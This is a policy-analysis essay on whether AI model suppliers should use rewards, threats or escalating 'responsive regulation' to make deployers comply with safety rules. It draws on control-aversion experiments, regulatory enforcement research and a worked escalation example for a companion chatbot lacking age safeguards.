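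A common argument for inducements relies on the idea that rewards work better than threats when deployers value their autonomy. On this view, deployers resist a threat because it takes away a choice they had, while an offer only adds a choice and so gives them nothing to resist. The claim about threats could be right even if the claim about rewards is wrong, so each needs its own evidence. Most of that evidence comes from experiments with students, and a little comes from surveys of dealers. Nobody appears to have tested AI deployers.

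The psychologist Jack Brehm named this resistance reactance in 1966, defining it as the urge to restore a freedom that someone seems to be taking away. Economists have mostly studied control aversion, a result they can measure in money. People show control aversion when they do less of what someone asks because that person has restricted their choices. Crowding out, the weakening of someone's own reasons to comply, is a broader idea because both rewards and threats can cause it.

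### A game in which control backfired

The best-known evidence of control aversion is an experiment that the economists Falk and Kosfeld reported in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). Two anonymous players, an agent and a principal, play one round. The agent starts with 120 units of money and the principal with none. The agent can transfer any amount to the principal, and the experimenters double it.

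The principal first decides whether to impose a minimum transfer or leave the agent free. The minimum is 5, 10 or 20 units, depending on the version of the game. Before learning the principal's decision, each agent names one transfer for if there is a minimum and another for if there isn't, and the principal's decision determines which one counts. Falk and Kosfeld could therefore see how the same person reacted to both.

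A selfish agent would give nothing if free to choose and exactly the minimum if one were imposed, so a principal who expects selfish agents should always impose one. An agent who would have given 30 units anyway has no financial reason to care about a minimum of 10.

Many agents did care whether the principal imposed a minimum. With a minimum of 5 units, agents gave an average of 25.1 when left free and 12.2 when the principal imposed it. With a minimum of 10, the averages were 23.0 and 17.5. With a minimum of 20, the gains and losses from control roughly cancelled out. Most principals expected this, and more than 70 per cent left the agent free when the minimum they could impose was 5 or 10.

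*Hidden Costs of Control* (Ploner, Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer, 2010) breaks these averages down by type of agent. When the principal required a minimum transfer of 10, a quarter of the agents gave about 11 units instead of 2, 18 per cent gave the same amount either way, and the other 57 per cent cut their transfers from about 32 units to 19. Averaged over all agents, control gained the principal roughly 2 units from people who would have given almost nothing and lost nearly 8 from people who would have been generous.

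In another version, the experimenters, not the principal, imposed the minimum of 10, and the harm disappeared. Agents apparently minded that the principal had chosen the limit, rather than the limit itself.

The agent in this game can't disobey the minimum, so the minimum is more like a content filter that a deployer can't switch off than a threat. The game therefore shows how much people do beyond the compulsory part, not whether they comply under pressure.

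### Later experiments found a smaller effect

Ploner and colleagues repeated the game three times with 364 students, using the original software and nearly the same instructions. They ran the first and third experiments in Jena, in eastern Germany, and the second in Trento, in northern Italy. Each pair of figures in the table shows the average transfer when the agent was free, then when the principal imposed the minimum.

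| Experiment | Minimum of 5 | Minimum of 10 | Agents who gave less under control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falk and Kosfeld | 25.1, then 12.2 | 23.0, then 17.5 | 64% and 57% |
| Jena, all subjects of study | 16.7, then 13.8 | 13.8, then 14.7 | 40% and 28% |
| Trento, mostly business and economics | 11.2, then 12.1 | 9.5, then 12.5 | 29% and 23% |
| Jena, mostly business and economics | 20.5, then 15.5 | 16.0, then 13.8 | 41% and 45% |

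Some people in every group gave less under control, but this hidden cost was mostly small and rarely outweighed what the principal gained from forcing selfish agents to give something. In *Hidden costs of control*, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011) added a fourth repetition, bringing the total to 476 students, and reached the same conclusion.

Agents gave similar amounts under control in all these experiments. Without control, the amounts varied much more, from 25 units in the original to about 10 in Trento. A principal who imposes control therefore has less goodwill to lose when agents would have given little anyway. By analogy, a supplier risks more by threatening a hospital that already tests its chatbot thoroughly than by threatening a firm that does the least it can.

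The students' stated reactions to control also differed from their behavior. After the game, they read five imaginary workplace scenarios and rated how motivated they would feel. In each one, they reported less motivation if the boss controlled the worker than if the boss trusted the worker, as Falk and Kosfeld's subjects had. But they had reacted only weakly to control in the game, when their own money was at stake.

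To investigate this gap, Ploner and colleagues ran the game with another 228 students, who received a flat fee whatever they chose. This time control did more harm than good, and the average transfer fell from 27.8 units to 20.6 when a minimum of 10 was imposed. People seem readier to protest against control when protesting doesn't reduce their pay. A supplier that asks its customers how they would react to a new threat should therefore expect them to overstate their reaction, and the same bias could affect surveys that ask dealers how they feel about a manufacturer.

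Even the real stakes were small. In the repetitions, the agent's 120 units were worth 12 euros, so an agent could make a point without losing much money. A deployer that gives up its model on principle might lose its business. That should make open defiance rarer, though it wouldn't stop a firm from withholding help that the supplier can't observe.

### Control aversion depends on who the people are

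Ploner and colleagues think the original result may reflect the particular students in Zurich as much as the effect of control, but they couldn't get the information on those students to check. In their own data, German economics students were more control-averse than Italian ones, while students of other subjects did not differ clearly between the two places.

Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020), in *State Coercion and Control Aversion*, tested whether experience of state coercion affects control aversion. They ran an extended version of the game online with 721 Germans of working age. Until 1990, East Germans had lived under a state that watched and restricted them, while West Germans had lived in a liberal democracy. West Germans were more averse to control than East Germans, but only among people born before 1980. The difference was not significant among younger people, who had grown up mostly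 in a reunified country.

Easterners and westerners put in about the same effort when nobody controlled them. Westerners reacted badly to control more often, but the easterners and westerners who did react badly cut their effort by similar amounts. People who had moved between the two parts of the country still behaved like people in the part they had left. None of the demographic or work-related characteristics that Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer examined had a significant effect.

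The participants were individuals, not companies, but they came from the working population, so they are a better guide than students to the people who run deployers. AI suppliers sell in many countries with very different histories, so the same warning letter could cause little trouble in one market and a good deal in another. A supplier couldn't predict which from the customer's size or industry.

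### People may reward trust rather than resent limits

If people dislike control because it removes options, it shouldn't matter who imposes it. Burdin, Halliday and Landini (2018), in *The hidden benefits of abstaining from control*, tested this with 235 students at the University of Massachusetts in Amherst. In one version, the principal could require the agent to give at least 10, as before. In the other, a third person made that decision and received $5 regardless of what the agent gave.

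| Who decides | Average transfer with the minimum | Average transfer without it |
|---|---|---|
| The principal, who gains from the transfer | 17.5 | 21.2 |
| A third person, who gains nothing | 18.0 | 12.9 |

Agents gave about the same under the minimum whether the principal or the third person had imposed it. Without a minimum, they gave much more if the principal had chosen to trust them. When the third person decided, only 4 per cent of agents gave less with the minimum imposed, against 42 per cent when the principal decided.

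Burdin and colleagues conclude that agents rewarded principals for their trust rather than punishing them for control, and that a desire for autonomy doesn't explain behaviour in this game. Agents who scored high on a standard questionnaire about how much they value making their own choices were no more likely to cut their transfers under control.

This weakens the claim that threats provoke reactance, at least in this setting. But only 38 agents took part when the principal decided and 53 when the third person did. The difference between 21.2 and 12.9 was barely statistically significant, and the difference between 21.2 and 17.5 was not significant. A game about a few dollars may also not involve the kind of autonomy that a founder cares about. Burdin and colleagues limit their conclusion to this "highly stylized" setting.

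The result suggests that deployers will resent a requirement less if an outsider, such as a regulator or an independent standards body, sets it instead of the supplier. But the supplier can then no longer earn goodwill by choosing to trust its customers. AI suppliers probably earn no such goodwill now, because their terms usually reserve the right to end access, and few customers would see that as trust.

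Whether a supplier addresses all its customers or only one may also matter. Aimone and Butera (2016), in *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives*, used a game with a principal, an agent and an investor. Control caused less harm when the principal set a rule in advance for all agents than when the principal restricted a particular agent. A usage policy for every customer resembles the general rule, while a letter making a special demand of one tutoring company resembles the individual restriction, and the company may well wonder why the supplier singled it out.

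### Threatened fines, and a test outside the laboratory

Fehr and Rockenbach's *Detrimental effects of sanctions on human altruism* (2003) tested something closer to a threat in the sense used here, because the person under pressure could still refuse. An investor sent money to a trustee, the experimenters tripled it, and the trustee decided how much to return. In one version, the investor could announce a fine for returning less than a stated amount. Trustees returned less when the investor threatened the fine than when no fine was possible, and they returned the most when the investor could have threatened it but didn't. The threat reduced returns most when the investor used it to claim a large share of the money.

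By the same logic, a deployer may accept a sanction that protects children and resent one that protects the supplier from competitors.

Trustees also had a reason for gratitude that deployers may lack. As Ploner and colleagues point out, an investor who sends money makes the trustee richer, and the trustee may be returning a favour. Falk and Kosfeld's principal gives the agent nothing, so their game separates trust from payment better. A deployer has usually paid the market price for its model and may not feel it owes the supplier anything.

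*Is There a Hidden Cost of Control in Naturally Occurring Markets?*, however, reports a field experiment with data from nearly 3,000 households. It found little sign that control backfired in an actual labour market, although the workers did respond to generosity. They worked hardest when the reward depended on what they did, and less hard when it was unconditional. This counts in favour of inducements because conditional rewards drew more effort, not because threats did harm, and the workers were again individuals rather than organisations.

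### Rewards can feel controlling too

The other half of the argument is that a reward leaves the deployer's sense of choice intact. Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, gives a reason to doubt this. According to the theory, people need to feel that they are the source of their own actions. A reward can weaken that feeling, because someone who acts to earn it may begin to see the action as the idea of whoever offered the reward.

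Suppose a firm checks its users' identities to keep fraudsters off its service, and its supplier then offers a discount for the checks. The firm's managers may come to see the checks as something they do for the discount, and drop them when it ends. The supplier would then have less compliance than if it had never offered the discount.

Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999) combined 128 experiments on this effect in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation*. In a typical experiment, people work on an interesting puzzle, and some receive a reward. The experimenter then leaves them alone and records how long they carry on with the puzzle for its own sake. The figures below are standardised differences (d) between rewarded and unrewarded people.

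| What earned the reward | Effect on carrying on afterwards (d) |
|---|---|
| Taking part | −0.40 |
| Finishing the task | −0.36 |
| Doing the task well | −0.28 |
| Praise instead of a material reward | +0.33 |

An effect of −0.36 is moderate. If persistence follows a bell curve, there is about a 60 per cent chance that a randomly chosen person who got no reward will persist longer than one who got a reward.

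Critics accept that rewards can reduce intrinsic motivation, but think this happens in fewer situations. Cameron, Banko and Pierce (2001), in *Pervasive Negative Effects of Rewards on Intrinsic Motivation*, separated interesting tasks from dull ones. They found harm when people already enjoyed the task and the experimenter had promised a material reward that was only loosely tied to their performance. For dull tasks, rewards made people more likely to continue afterwards.

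The critics' distinction helps suppliers, since few people enjoy checking passports or keeping logs. But a firm can have its own reasons for doing a dull task, such as professional pride or concern for patients, and puzzle experiments provide little evidence about whether a discount would weaken those reasons. The risk seems greatest for deployers that already take safety seriously.

Both reviews mainly measure what people do after the reward stops. Crowding out is a smaller risk for a supplier that plans to keep a discount permanently than for one that offers it for a year to start a new practice.

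### What dealers made of promises

Geyskens and colleagues applied this idea to companies. They expected a manufacturer's promises to make dealers happier with their profits but reduce their sense of autonomy, because a dealer that acts to earn a bonus is following the manufacturer's plan.

The African study that contradicted this theory, published as *Influence Strategies and Channel Member Satisfaction in Cameroon* (2012), examined brewers and their retailers. The brewers' promises left both the retailers' own motivation and their autonomy intact. The researchers suggest that firms in some Western countries might still react as the theory predicts. They expected an authoritarian style of management but found that the brewers relied most on exchanging information.

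The retailers were much weaker than the brewers. *Relationships between Breweries and Retailers in Cameroon* reports that, in the same market, a retailer generally needs a particular supplier more than the supplier needs the retailer, and may give in to pressure despite its frustration. A shop that never expected much independence may not feel that a bonus takes any away, but an American software company might, so it remains unclear whether rewards would still work better for most AI deployers.

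In AI, the conditions attached to a reward may bother deployers more than the reward itself. A security firm that joins Anthropic's verification programme usually has to let Anthropic retain its data, which leaves the firm with less privacy. A firm that values its independence may therefore turn down an offer that seems generous.

### Adding resentment to the compliance condition

The basic compliance condition sets the cost of complying, c, against the expected reward and penalty, p(R + F). If yielding to a threat also costs the deployer r, in wounded pride or lost independence, the condition becomes

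c ≤ p(R + F) − r.

In the earlier example, where costs ranged evenly up to $10,000 a year, the threat of cut-off was worth $1,500 to a weakly dependent deployer and $10,000 to a heavily dependent one. If r is $1,000, those values fall to $500 and $9,000.

| Scheme | Weakly dependent deployers that comply | Heavily dependent deployers that comply |
|---|---|---|
| Threat of cut-off, no resentment | 15% | 100% |
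| Threat of cut-off, $1,000 of resentment | 5% | 90% |
| $8,000 reward, no resentment | 40% | 40% |
| $8,000 reward, $1,000 of resentment | 30% | 30% |

Resentment reduces the threat's effect on compliance by 10 percentage points in both groups, which is two-thirds of the effect on weakly dependent deployers but only a tenth of the effect on heavily dependent ones. The reward already worked better than the threat for the weakly dependent group, and the threat still works far better for the heavily dependent group. r would have to reach $6,000, more than the average cost of the identity checks, for the two methods to secure equal compliance among heavily dependent deployers.

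The last row of the table assumes that deployers dislike working for a reward as much as they dislike yielding to a threat. The reward then loses the same 10 points, so resentment gives it no extra advantage. How far autonomy favours rewards therefore depends on how much more deployers resent threats than rewards, not just on how strongly they dislike threats.

If only the threat causes resentment, it secures more compliance than the reward when dependence is above $10,000, instead of $8,000. The threshold rises by $2,000 because the supplier catches only half of the violators, so it takes a $2,000 penalty to offset $1,000 of resentment. If the supplier caught one in ten, it would take a $10,000 penalty. A little resentment can therefore make a threat fail when the requirement is hard to check, such as human review.

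The result also depends on the condition's assumption that a deployer feels resentment only if it gives in. A deployer that is equally angry whether or not it complies has no reason to let the anger affect that choice, so compliance stays at 15 and 100 per cent. The anger would affect other decisions, perhaps whether to look for another supplier.

Dependence and resentment are probably also related. A firm that cares a lot about its independence may have downloaded a model's weights or built its product to run on several models. It would then have a high r and a low S, and a threat would fail for both reasons. But a supplier's most dependent customers may include many that never minded depending on it. No data exist on r for any deployer, so $1,000 is only an illustration.

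### Founders, large companies and the people who do the work

The experiments had only individuals as players, and no study seems to have tested whether firms are control-averse. Because a company has no feelings, the case for r depends on how the people who make its decisions feel about being controlled, and on any business reasons the company has to resist.

In a founder-led company, one person's values can decide whether the company complies with a safety requirement. Jason Rohrer could refuse to monitor conversations on Project December, and accept the loss of GPT-3, without asking a board. His refusal fits reactance and an ordinary moral objection equally well. He might also have refused a discount offered in exchange for monitoring, and if so, the value he placed on autonomy gave OpenAI no reason to prefer a reward to a threat.

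At a large bank, a supplier's demand would probably go to lawyers and compliance staff, who handle such demands every week and don't personally pay for the checks. They would have to justify a refusal to their superiors, and feeling insulted would be a poor reason. This should make r smaller at large deployers than at founder-led ones, though that is a guess about how companies work.

Large organisations can still value autonomy for practical reasons. A company that gives in once may expect further demands, and it can estimate what they would cost. The US Department of Defense is very unlike a founder-led start-up, yet it would not let Anthropic decide which lawful uses of Claude were acceptable. A military has obvious reasons to want control over its tools, whatever its officials feel. Rewards would not remove this resistance if the supplier kept the same control.

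Individual reactions can also matter after a large organization, such as a hospital, has agreed to comply. Its managers may accept the supplier's demand calmly, but an engineer has to build the filter and a nurse has to review the chatbot's answers. These employees may work less carefully if the only reason they are given is that the supplier will otherwise cut the hospital off. They are individuals doing partly voluntary work, so the experiments apply better to them than to the hospital as a whole.

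### Compliance now and cooperation later

Whether rewards work better also depends on what the supplier wants from the deployer. Autonomy seems to matter least when the supplier wants immediate compliance. Firms that depend heavily on the other side generally give in, as the long-standing Gap factories did. The control games don't contradict this, because agents in them couldn't go below the minimum.

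Control more easily reduces effort beyond the minimum. In the first Jena experiment, imposing a minimum transfer of 10 units hardly changed the average but greatly narrowed the spread. Without the minimum, a quarter of the agents gave nothing and a quarter gave 30 units or more. With it, nobody could give less than 10, but the cutoff for the most generous quarter fell to 15.

A supplier would accept that trade for a ban on writing malware, because it mainly needs to stop the worst deployers. It might not accept it for the safety of a companion app for teenagers. No policy can list every way a long conversation can go wrong, so the supplier relies on developers to look for problems the policy doesn't mention. If a threat makes those developers do only what the written rule requires, the loss could outweigh the gain from better compliance by careless firms.

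Coercion probably also makes deployers less candid about incidents, though no one seems to have measured this. A company that reports a failure gives its supplier evidence that could be used to suspend it, and resentment gives it another reason to keep quiet. A badly designed reward can also discourage reporting. A deployer that gets a discount for having no incidents loses money each time it reports one. Suppliers could avoid this by paying for reports, or at least by promising not to withdraw a discount because of them.

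Finally, a supplier may also lose the customer. A deployer that yields because it has no alternative can leave once it finds one, and until then the supplier may mistake compliance for agreement. Latitude added the filter that OpenAI wanted for AI Dungeon and later moved to other suppliers, but there are several possible reasons for the move, and resentment may not be one of them.

The heavily dependent deployers in the example show how quickly this could happen. Suppose a rival releases a compatible model, cutting the cost of switching from $20,000 to $10,000. With $1,000 of resentment, compliance under the threat falls from 90 to 40 per cent, the same as under the reward. Compliance under the reward stays at 40 per cent, provided deployers don't resent the reward and the rival doesn't offer them a better one.

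## Combining rewards with restrained threats

A supplier can offer every deployer help and rewards, such as a discount, and threaten suspension only for those that leave a known fault unrepaired. Gap did something similar when it added a threat to the support it already gave failing factories. How well this works may depend on the order of the steps and on how fairly the supplier carries them out. Most of the evidence comes from government regulators and the firms they inspect, and some comes from simulations of AI developers. Nobody seems to have tested such a sequence on AI deployers.

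### How responsive regulation works

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) gives the best-known account of how to mix persuasion with sanctions. For example, an inspector who finds a machine without a safety guard first explains the danger and how to fix it. If the owner does nothing, the inspector sends a formal warning, then imposes a fine, and may finally close the factory. If the owner fits the guard at any point, the inspector goes back to ordinary visits. The steps form a pyramid because most cases should end at the bottom, where the measures are cheap and mild.

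Gunningham (2023) describes regulators that escalate only where dialogue fails and step back when a firm responds well. These regulators can therefore treat two factories with the same missing machine guard quite differently, depending on how each firm responds.

According to Braithwaite's *Responsive regulation*, an online summary of the theory, a regulator that shows it can take harsher steps gives firms a reason to cooperate while the steps are still mild. The regulator also needs steps in between. An inspector who can only close factories will probably not close one over a missing machine guard, and the owners know it. An AI supplier whose only sanction is ending access has the same problem with a customer that forgets to send user identifiers.

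How the regulator talks to the firm matters too. In *Responsive Regulation and Taxation*, Valerie Braithwaite (2007) says officials should explain their disapproval fully, show respect, supply missing information and listen to objections, but still apply sanctions firmly if someone makes no genuine effort.

Braithwaite argues in *Rewards and Regulation* (2002) that offering a reward halfway up the pyramid creates moral hazard, because a firm could misbehave to get it. He thinks financial rewards can work at the bottom if everyone can easily measure the conduct, the firm is weaker than the regulator, and the firm can't quietly subvert the scheme. He thinks praise and letters of recognition work more consistently.

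An AI supplier's discount for deployers who send user identifiers meets the measurement condition, but a discount for those who use human review doesn't. The supplier should offer any discount to all deployers from the start, and never in exchange for ending a violation.

### What happened when researchers tested it

The best evidence for escalation comes from American industrial plants. The US Environmental Protection Agency labels repeat air polluters "high priority violators", which brings more inspections and higher fines. One Texas oil refinery got the label in 2011 after a leak, and was fined double the usual amount for a minor release in 2012. It then invested twice in pollution control and returned to normal scrutiny in 2013.

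Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, used enforcement records to estimate how costly plants find investment, fines and being labelled a high priority violator, then simulated a system without escalation. Pollution damage would be 164 per cent higher if total fines stayed the same, and fines would have to be 519 per cent higher to keep damage the same. Escalation reduces the fines needed because it gives plants a reason to invest before they reach the next step. A draft by Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2019) found that raising fines more steeply for high priority violators would add little.

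These figures come from a model in which plants weigh their costs over many years, not from an experiment. Deployers can also often switch to another supplier, an option refineries don't have with the EPA.

Regulators may not follow the theory very often, though. In *Testing responsive regulation in regulatory enforcement* (2009), Nielsen and Parker asked firms how a regulator had reacted to them during investigations and how they had responded. They found little evidence that the regulator was lenient with firms that cooperated and tough with firms that resisted. Where it was, there was slight evidence that firms changed their behaviour, but none that they changed their attitudes. A more restorative style, aimed at repairing the relationship as well as the fault, improved attitudes but not behaviour.

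In a second analysis of the same survey, *The Fels Effect*, Parker and Nielsen (2011) used answers from 999 large Australian businesses to study the reputation of the country's competition and consumer regulator, whose former chairman was famous for attacking companies in the media. Of the businesses they could classify, about 46 per cent saw the regulator as threatening and rather unfair, 35 per cent as fair but unthreatening, and 19 per cent as both tough and fair.

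Businesses that found the regulator unthreatening did less to manage their own compliance. Those that saw it as tough and fair did about as much as those that only felt threatened, but they felt a stronger duty to obey the law and were less inclined to resist. Parker and Nielsen conclude that being both strong and fair improves behaviour as well as attitudes, but their figures support the claim about attitudes much better than the claim about behaviour. After controlling for factors such as a firm's size and resources, the expected likelihood and severity of enforcement had a standardised coefficient of 0.23 with compliance management, while the coefficient for fairness was 0.02, indistinguishable from zero. A firm's resources had a larger coefficient than either, at 0.34.

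In one result that goes against the theory, businesses that thought the regulator was willing to change its mind did slightly less to manage compliance. The survey relies on managers describing their own firms at one point in time, so these links may not be causal. It also measures internal procedures, not violations. Still, it gives a supplier no reason to think that treating deployers fairly would weaken its threats.

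Treating deployers fairly is difficult. Mascini and Van Wijk (2009), in *Responsive regulation at the Dutch Food and Consumer Product Safety Authority*, found that inspectors handled comparable cases differently and that firms felt more coerced than the inspectors intended. An AI supplier could automate its notices to treat similar cases alike, but deployers might find an automated notice even more threatening than one from a person.

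Research on corporate crime supports combining methods more generally. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 58 studies and found a consistent deterrent effect only where authorities used several methods together. *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, a summary of related work by the US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions, reports that punitive sanctions alone had no significant effect on companies across ten studies. These findings are a reason to combine inspections, education and penalties, but they don't show that a discount should be included.

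### Delay, repeated contact and the second warning

Escalation is slow. If each step takes two weeks, a customer can keep selling a dangerous product for two months while it exchanges letters with the supplier. The supplier can reduce this problem by separating protective measures from penalties. For example, it could apply its own filter to the customer's traffic from the first day and still give the customer weeks to fix the fault before imposing any penalty.

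The method also needs repeated contact, because a regulator has to see how a firm responds before choosing the next step. API suppliers have regular contact with their customers, who send requests every day, but they have too many customers to hold a real conversation with each. A small firm may also miss a deadline because it has no engineer to spare, rather than because it refuses to comply. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2007) objects to the theory on related grounds, arguing that regulators should respond to how a firm operates and thinks, and to their own institution's limits, as well as to the firm's attitude.

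Firms may also learn that the first warning carries no penalty. Suppose age checks cost a firm $3,000 a month, and the supplier has a 20 per cent chance each month of noticing that they are missing. A firm that skips the checks will get a notice after five months, on average. If the notice allows one more month to comply, the firm saves an average of $18,000 by waiting and pays no penalty.

The first notice would have to cost the app $18,000 to remove that gain entirely, which is harsh for an honest mistake. A supplier could instead give each customer one free notice per requirement and respond to any relapse at a higher step, as the EPA did when it doubled the refinery's fine. It could also deny the free notice to a customer that plainly knew about the fault, as Colorado's law does with its cure period. A firm that can plausibly claim ignorance would still gain something by waiting.

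### What makes a threat restrained

A restrained threat has six features: a published rule, evidence shown to the deployer, time to fix the fault, proportionate steps, an appeal, and restored access once the fault is fixed. No study has tested all six together, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

Proportionate steps have the strongest support, which comes from the EPA estimates. These estimates also give some support to allowing time for repairs and restoring access, because the system that Blundell and colleagues modelled included both. Their 2019 draft estimates that high priority status, apart from the fines themselves, costs a plant on average the equivalent of a $10,900 fine every quarter. Plants invest partly to end that cost. A permanent label would remove that reason to invest, and a deployer that has lost its access for good similarly has no reason to repair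 anything for the supplier's sake. Gap also usually gave its factories another chance, but it didn't compare this with dropping them at once.

The evidence for a published rule is less direct. In a laboratory game, a rule set in advance for everyone caused less resentment than a restriction on one person, and few of the German website owners had known about their fault before someone told them. That lack of awareness also makes it plausible that showing the deployer evidence of a fault would help. But every message in the German trial mentioned a tool for checking the site, so the trial can't isolate the tool's effect.

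Letting deployers appeal could plausibly raise compliance, but this is unproven. In the Australian survey, businesses that saw the regulator as just were less inclined to resist it, but they didn't manage compliance any better. The stronger argument for appeals is that suppliers make mistakes, such as the bans that Anthropic overturned.

Advocates of restraint disagree about how openly to threaten. Parker and Nielsen quote John Braithwaite's view that punishment should be "threatening in the background but never threatened in the foreground". In the German trial, however, first letters that mentioned fines worked better, though they were warnings rather than threats. A reasonable compromise is to list every sanction in the published rules and link to that list in a first notice that focuses on the repair.

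### Two simulations of mixed incentives

Researchers have also simulated mixed incentives in two computer models. Both concern AI developers or their regulators, not deployers, and in both the players tend to copy the strategy with the highest payoff.

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models private inspectors that a government pays to check AI developers. An inspector can buy good tests, which catch an unsafe developer 60 per cent of the time in the main example, or use cheap ones that never catch anyone. Developers see which kind of inspector they face before deciding whether to be safe.

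Paying inspectors only for catching violators fails to sustain safe behavior. Suppose good tests cost an inspector 1 unit more than cheap ones, catching a violator pays 1.2 units, and developers behave safely only when the tests are good. An inspector with good tests then catches nobody and loses 1 unit, while one with cheap tests breaks even. Inspectors therefore stop investing in good tests, and developers go back to being unsafe.

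In the scheme Bova and colleagues call "Vigilant Incentives", the government pays every inspector but takes the money back if the inspector missed something unsafe. An inspector with good tests now earns 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 units, while one with cheap tests loses its payment and earns nothing, so inspectors have a reason to buy good tests.

Inspectors have less incentive to invest in good tests if developers will be unsafe regardless. Each inspector in the model oversees two competing developers and keeps its payment only if it catches both. The chance of that is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so good tests bring in only 0.43 units on average and cost 1. The payment would have to exceed about 2.8 units for good tests to be worthwhile. Bova and colleagues see some merit in a lower payment, because inspectors then stop investing where they can't deter anyone, which limits over-regulation.

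In the model, the government eventually discovers every violation an inspector missed. A supplier can't discover every violation by deployers, although some come to light through complaints or the press. The idea also fits those who check deployers better than it fits deployers. A supplier could give a platform operator a discount for screening its customers and withdraw it if the operator misses a serious violator. Paying the operator for each violator it reports would instead give it a reason to let some in.

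In *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021) studied sanctions that apply only to developers that have promised to work safely. They used the same race between developers as in their earlier comparison of rewards and punishments. Before the race, two developers can make this promise to each other, and it binds only if both make it. If one breaks its promise, either the other developer or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down.

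In the model, when unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast and the risk of disaster is low, developers that decline to promise to be safe and race ahead do best. Racing is also best for the group in this case, and punishing every unsafe developer would have prevented it. At intermediate risks, the strategy of promising to be safe and punishing those that break the promise tends to spread, and unsafe behaviour falls. At high risks, developers are safe without any promise. If punishing a cheat slows the punisher as much as the cheat, some cheats survive.

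In this model, promises spread partly because developers that make them act safely only with partners that also promise. They race against anyone else, so a developer gains no advantage by declining to promise. A companion app, however, clearly shouldn't stop protecting children because a competitor refused to sign. A disaster in the model also harms only the developers' prospects, while a failure in a companion app harms its users. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that voluntary agreements don't account for harm to outsiders and so can't replace binding targets.

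For deployers, voluntary commitments therefore seem best suited to extra duties that come with extra access, as in the existing security programmes. A firm that declines both would keep its ordinary service, and the minimum rules would still apply to everyone.

### A companion chatbot without age safeguards

Suppose a company sells a companion chatbot for adults through a supplier's API but never asks users their age. The supplier could respond as follows. The waiting times and figures are invented.

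1. Free help. When the company registers a companion product, the supplier sends its rules on minors, ready-made filters and a test the company can run itself. It also offers every companion app $500 a month off for passing an independent check of its age safeguards.
2. Notice. The supplier's reviewers confirm that in 18 of 20 flagged conversations a user mentioned being under 16 and the chatbot carried on as before. The supplier sends the company redacted extracts, the rule and a 14-day deadline. Meanwhile it applies its own teenage filter to users who say they are minors.
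3. Formal warning. After 14 days, test accounts that claim to be 14 years old still get in, and the company has sent no plan. The supplier says that it will cap the app's traffic in seven days. If the company had sent a workable plan, the supplier would have extended the deadline.
4. Restriction. The same test fails again after seven days. The supplier caps traffic at its current level, so the app can't grow.
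5. Suspension. Another 30 days pass without a working safeguard, or the company moves its traffic to a second account. The supplier suspends the chatbot but leaves the company's other products running.
6. Restoration. The test accounts no longer get in, and a sample of real conversations confirms the repair. The supplier restores full access that day and returns to ordinary monitoring after three months. A relapse within a year starts at the formal warning.

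Once the company has been given notice, it can appeal to someone who works in neither enforcement nor sales. The penalty doesn't take effect until that person decides the appeal, but the filter for teenage users stays on in the meantime.

A company that never noticed the problem will probably leave the sequence at the second step. A stalling company has 51 days between the notice and suspension, unless it tries to evade the cap. It could also learn to recognise the test accounts, so the supplier must check real conversations before restoring access.

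This sequence depends on a supplier that sees the traffic and controls the model. Other deployers need a different version.

| Deployer | Observation that triggers action | Help or reward | Strongest step | What ends the sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted fine-tuner | The changed model fails a safety test, or its training data reward unsafe answers | A free test after every training run | Switching off the changed model, with the original still available | A retrained model passes the test |
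| Holder of downloaded weights | A complaint, a press report or something the holder published | Free classifiers, support and early access to the next model | Refusing support and future models, or suing under the licence | Evidence of a repair, which the supplier can rarely check |
| Platform operator | Flagged traffic or listings, or violators that the operator missed | A discount that the operator keeps unless it misses serious violators | Blocking one app, then new customers, then the operator | The operator removes the app and improves its checks |

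### When suspension should come first

Some misuse is too dangerous for a 14-day notice. The supplier should suspend access at once if a deployer's own staff are using a model to run a ransomware attack or produce sexual images of children, or if the companion chatbot has sexual conversations with users known to be children. Explaining the rule would achieve little in such cases, and the harm may be irreversible. Bova and colleagues, who generally favour milder penalties, also accept that a regulator may need to shut down something truly reckless.

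Suspending customers before investigating means accepting more mistakes. Suppose a wrongful suspension costs a customer $20,000, and a week's investigation would give a guilty customer time to do more harm. Immediate suspension does less damage on average if that harm exceeds about $2,200 when the supplier is 90 per cent sure of guilt, or $180,000 when it is only 10 per cent sure.

By the same calculation, a remote chance of helping someone build a biological weapon would justify suspending almost any deployer. A supplier therefore needs a short, published list of cases that allow immediate suspension, and a minimum standard of evidence. After suspending a deployer, it can still show restraint by sending the evidence within a day, hearing an appeal within a few days and restoring access quickly if the suspension was a mistake.

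It should also suspend as little as it can. If it suspended the whole tutoring app for what one user typed, a competitor could shut the app down by signing up and asking for malware.

### When the supplier is also a competitor

A supplier that sells its own companion app could use age safeguards to hold back a rival. It might set a standard that its own app doesn't meet, or take six weeks to review a repair when a day should be enough. Each step could look fair on its own. The danger is greatest with a dominant supplier, because the rival has no equally good supplier to switch to.

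Published rules alone won't stop a supplier from enforcing safety requirements unfairly against customers that compete with it, since the supplier writes the rules and decides when to enforce them. John Braithwaite argues that a third party needs to watch both a regulator and the firms it regulates, or money will corrupt the process. For a supplier, this could be an outside auditor who tests the supplier's own products in the same way as its customers' and hears appeals from competing customers. The supplier could also publish separate enforcement figures for those customers. If they made up 5 per cent of customers but 30 per cent of suspensions, a competition authority would have good reason to ask why, though they might simply do riskier work.

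Deployers can also abuse the argument. Parker and Nielsen point out that large businesses may complain of unfair procedure to weaken a regulator that would otherwise make them change. A companion app that doesn't want to pay for age checks has an interest in calling them anticompetitive. An outside test of both companies' products would help here too, because it would show whether the app protects children and whether the supplier's own app does any better.
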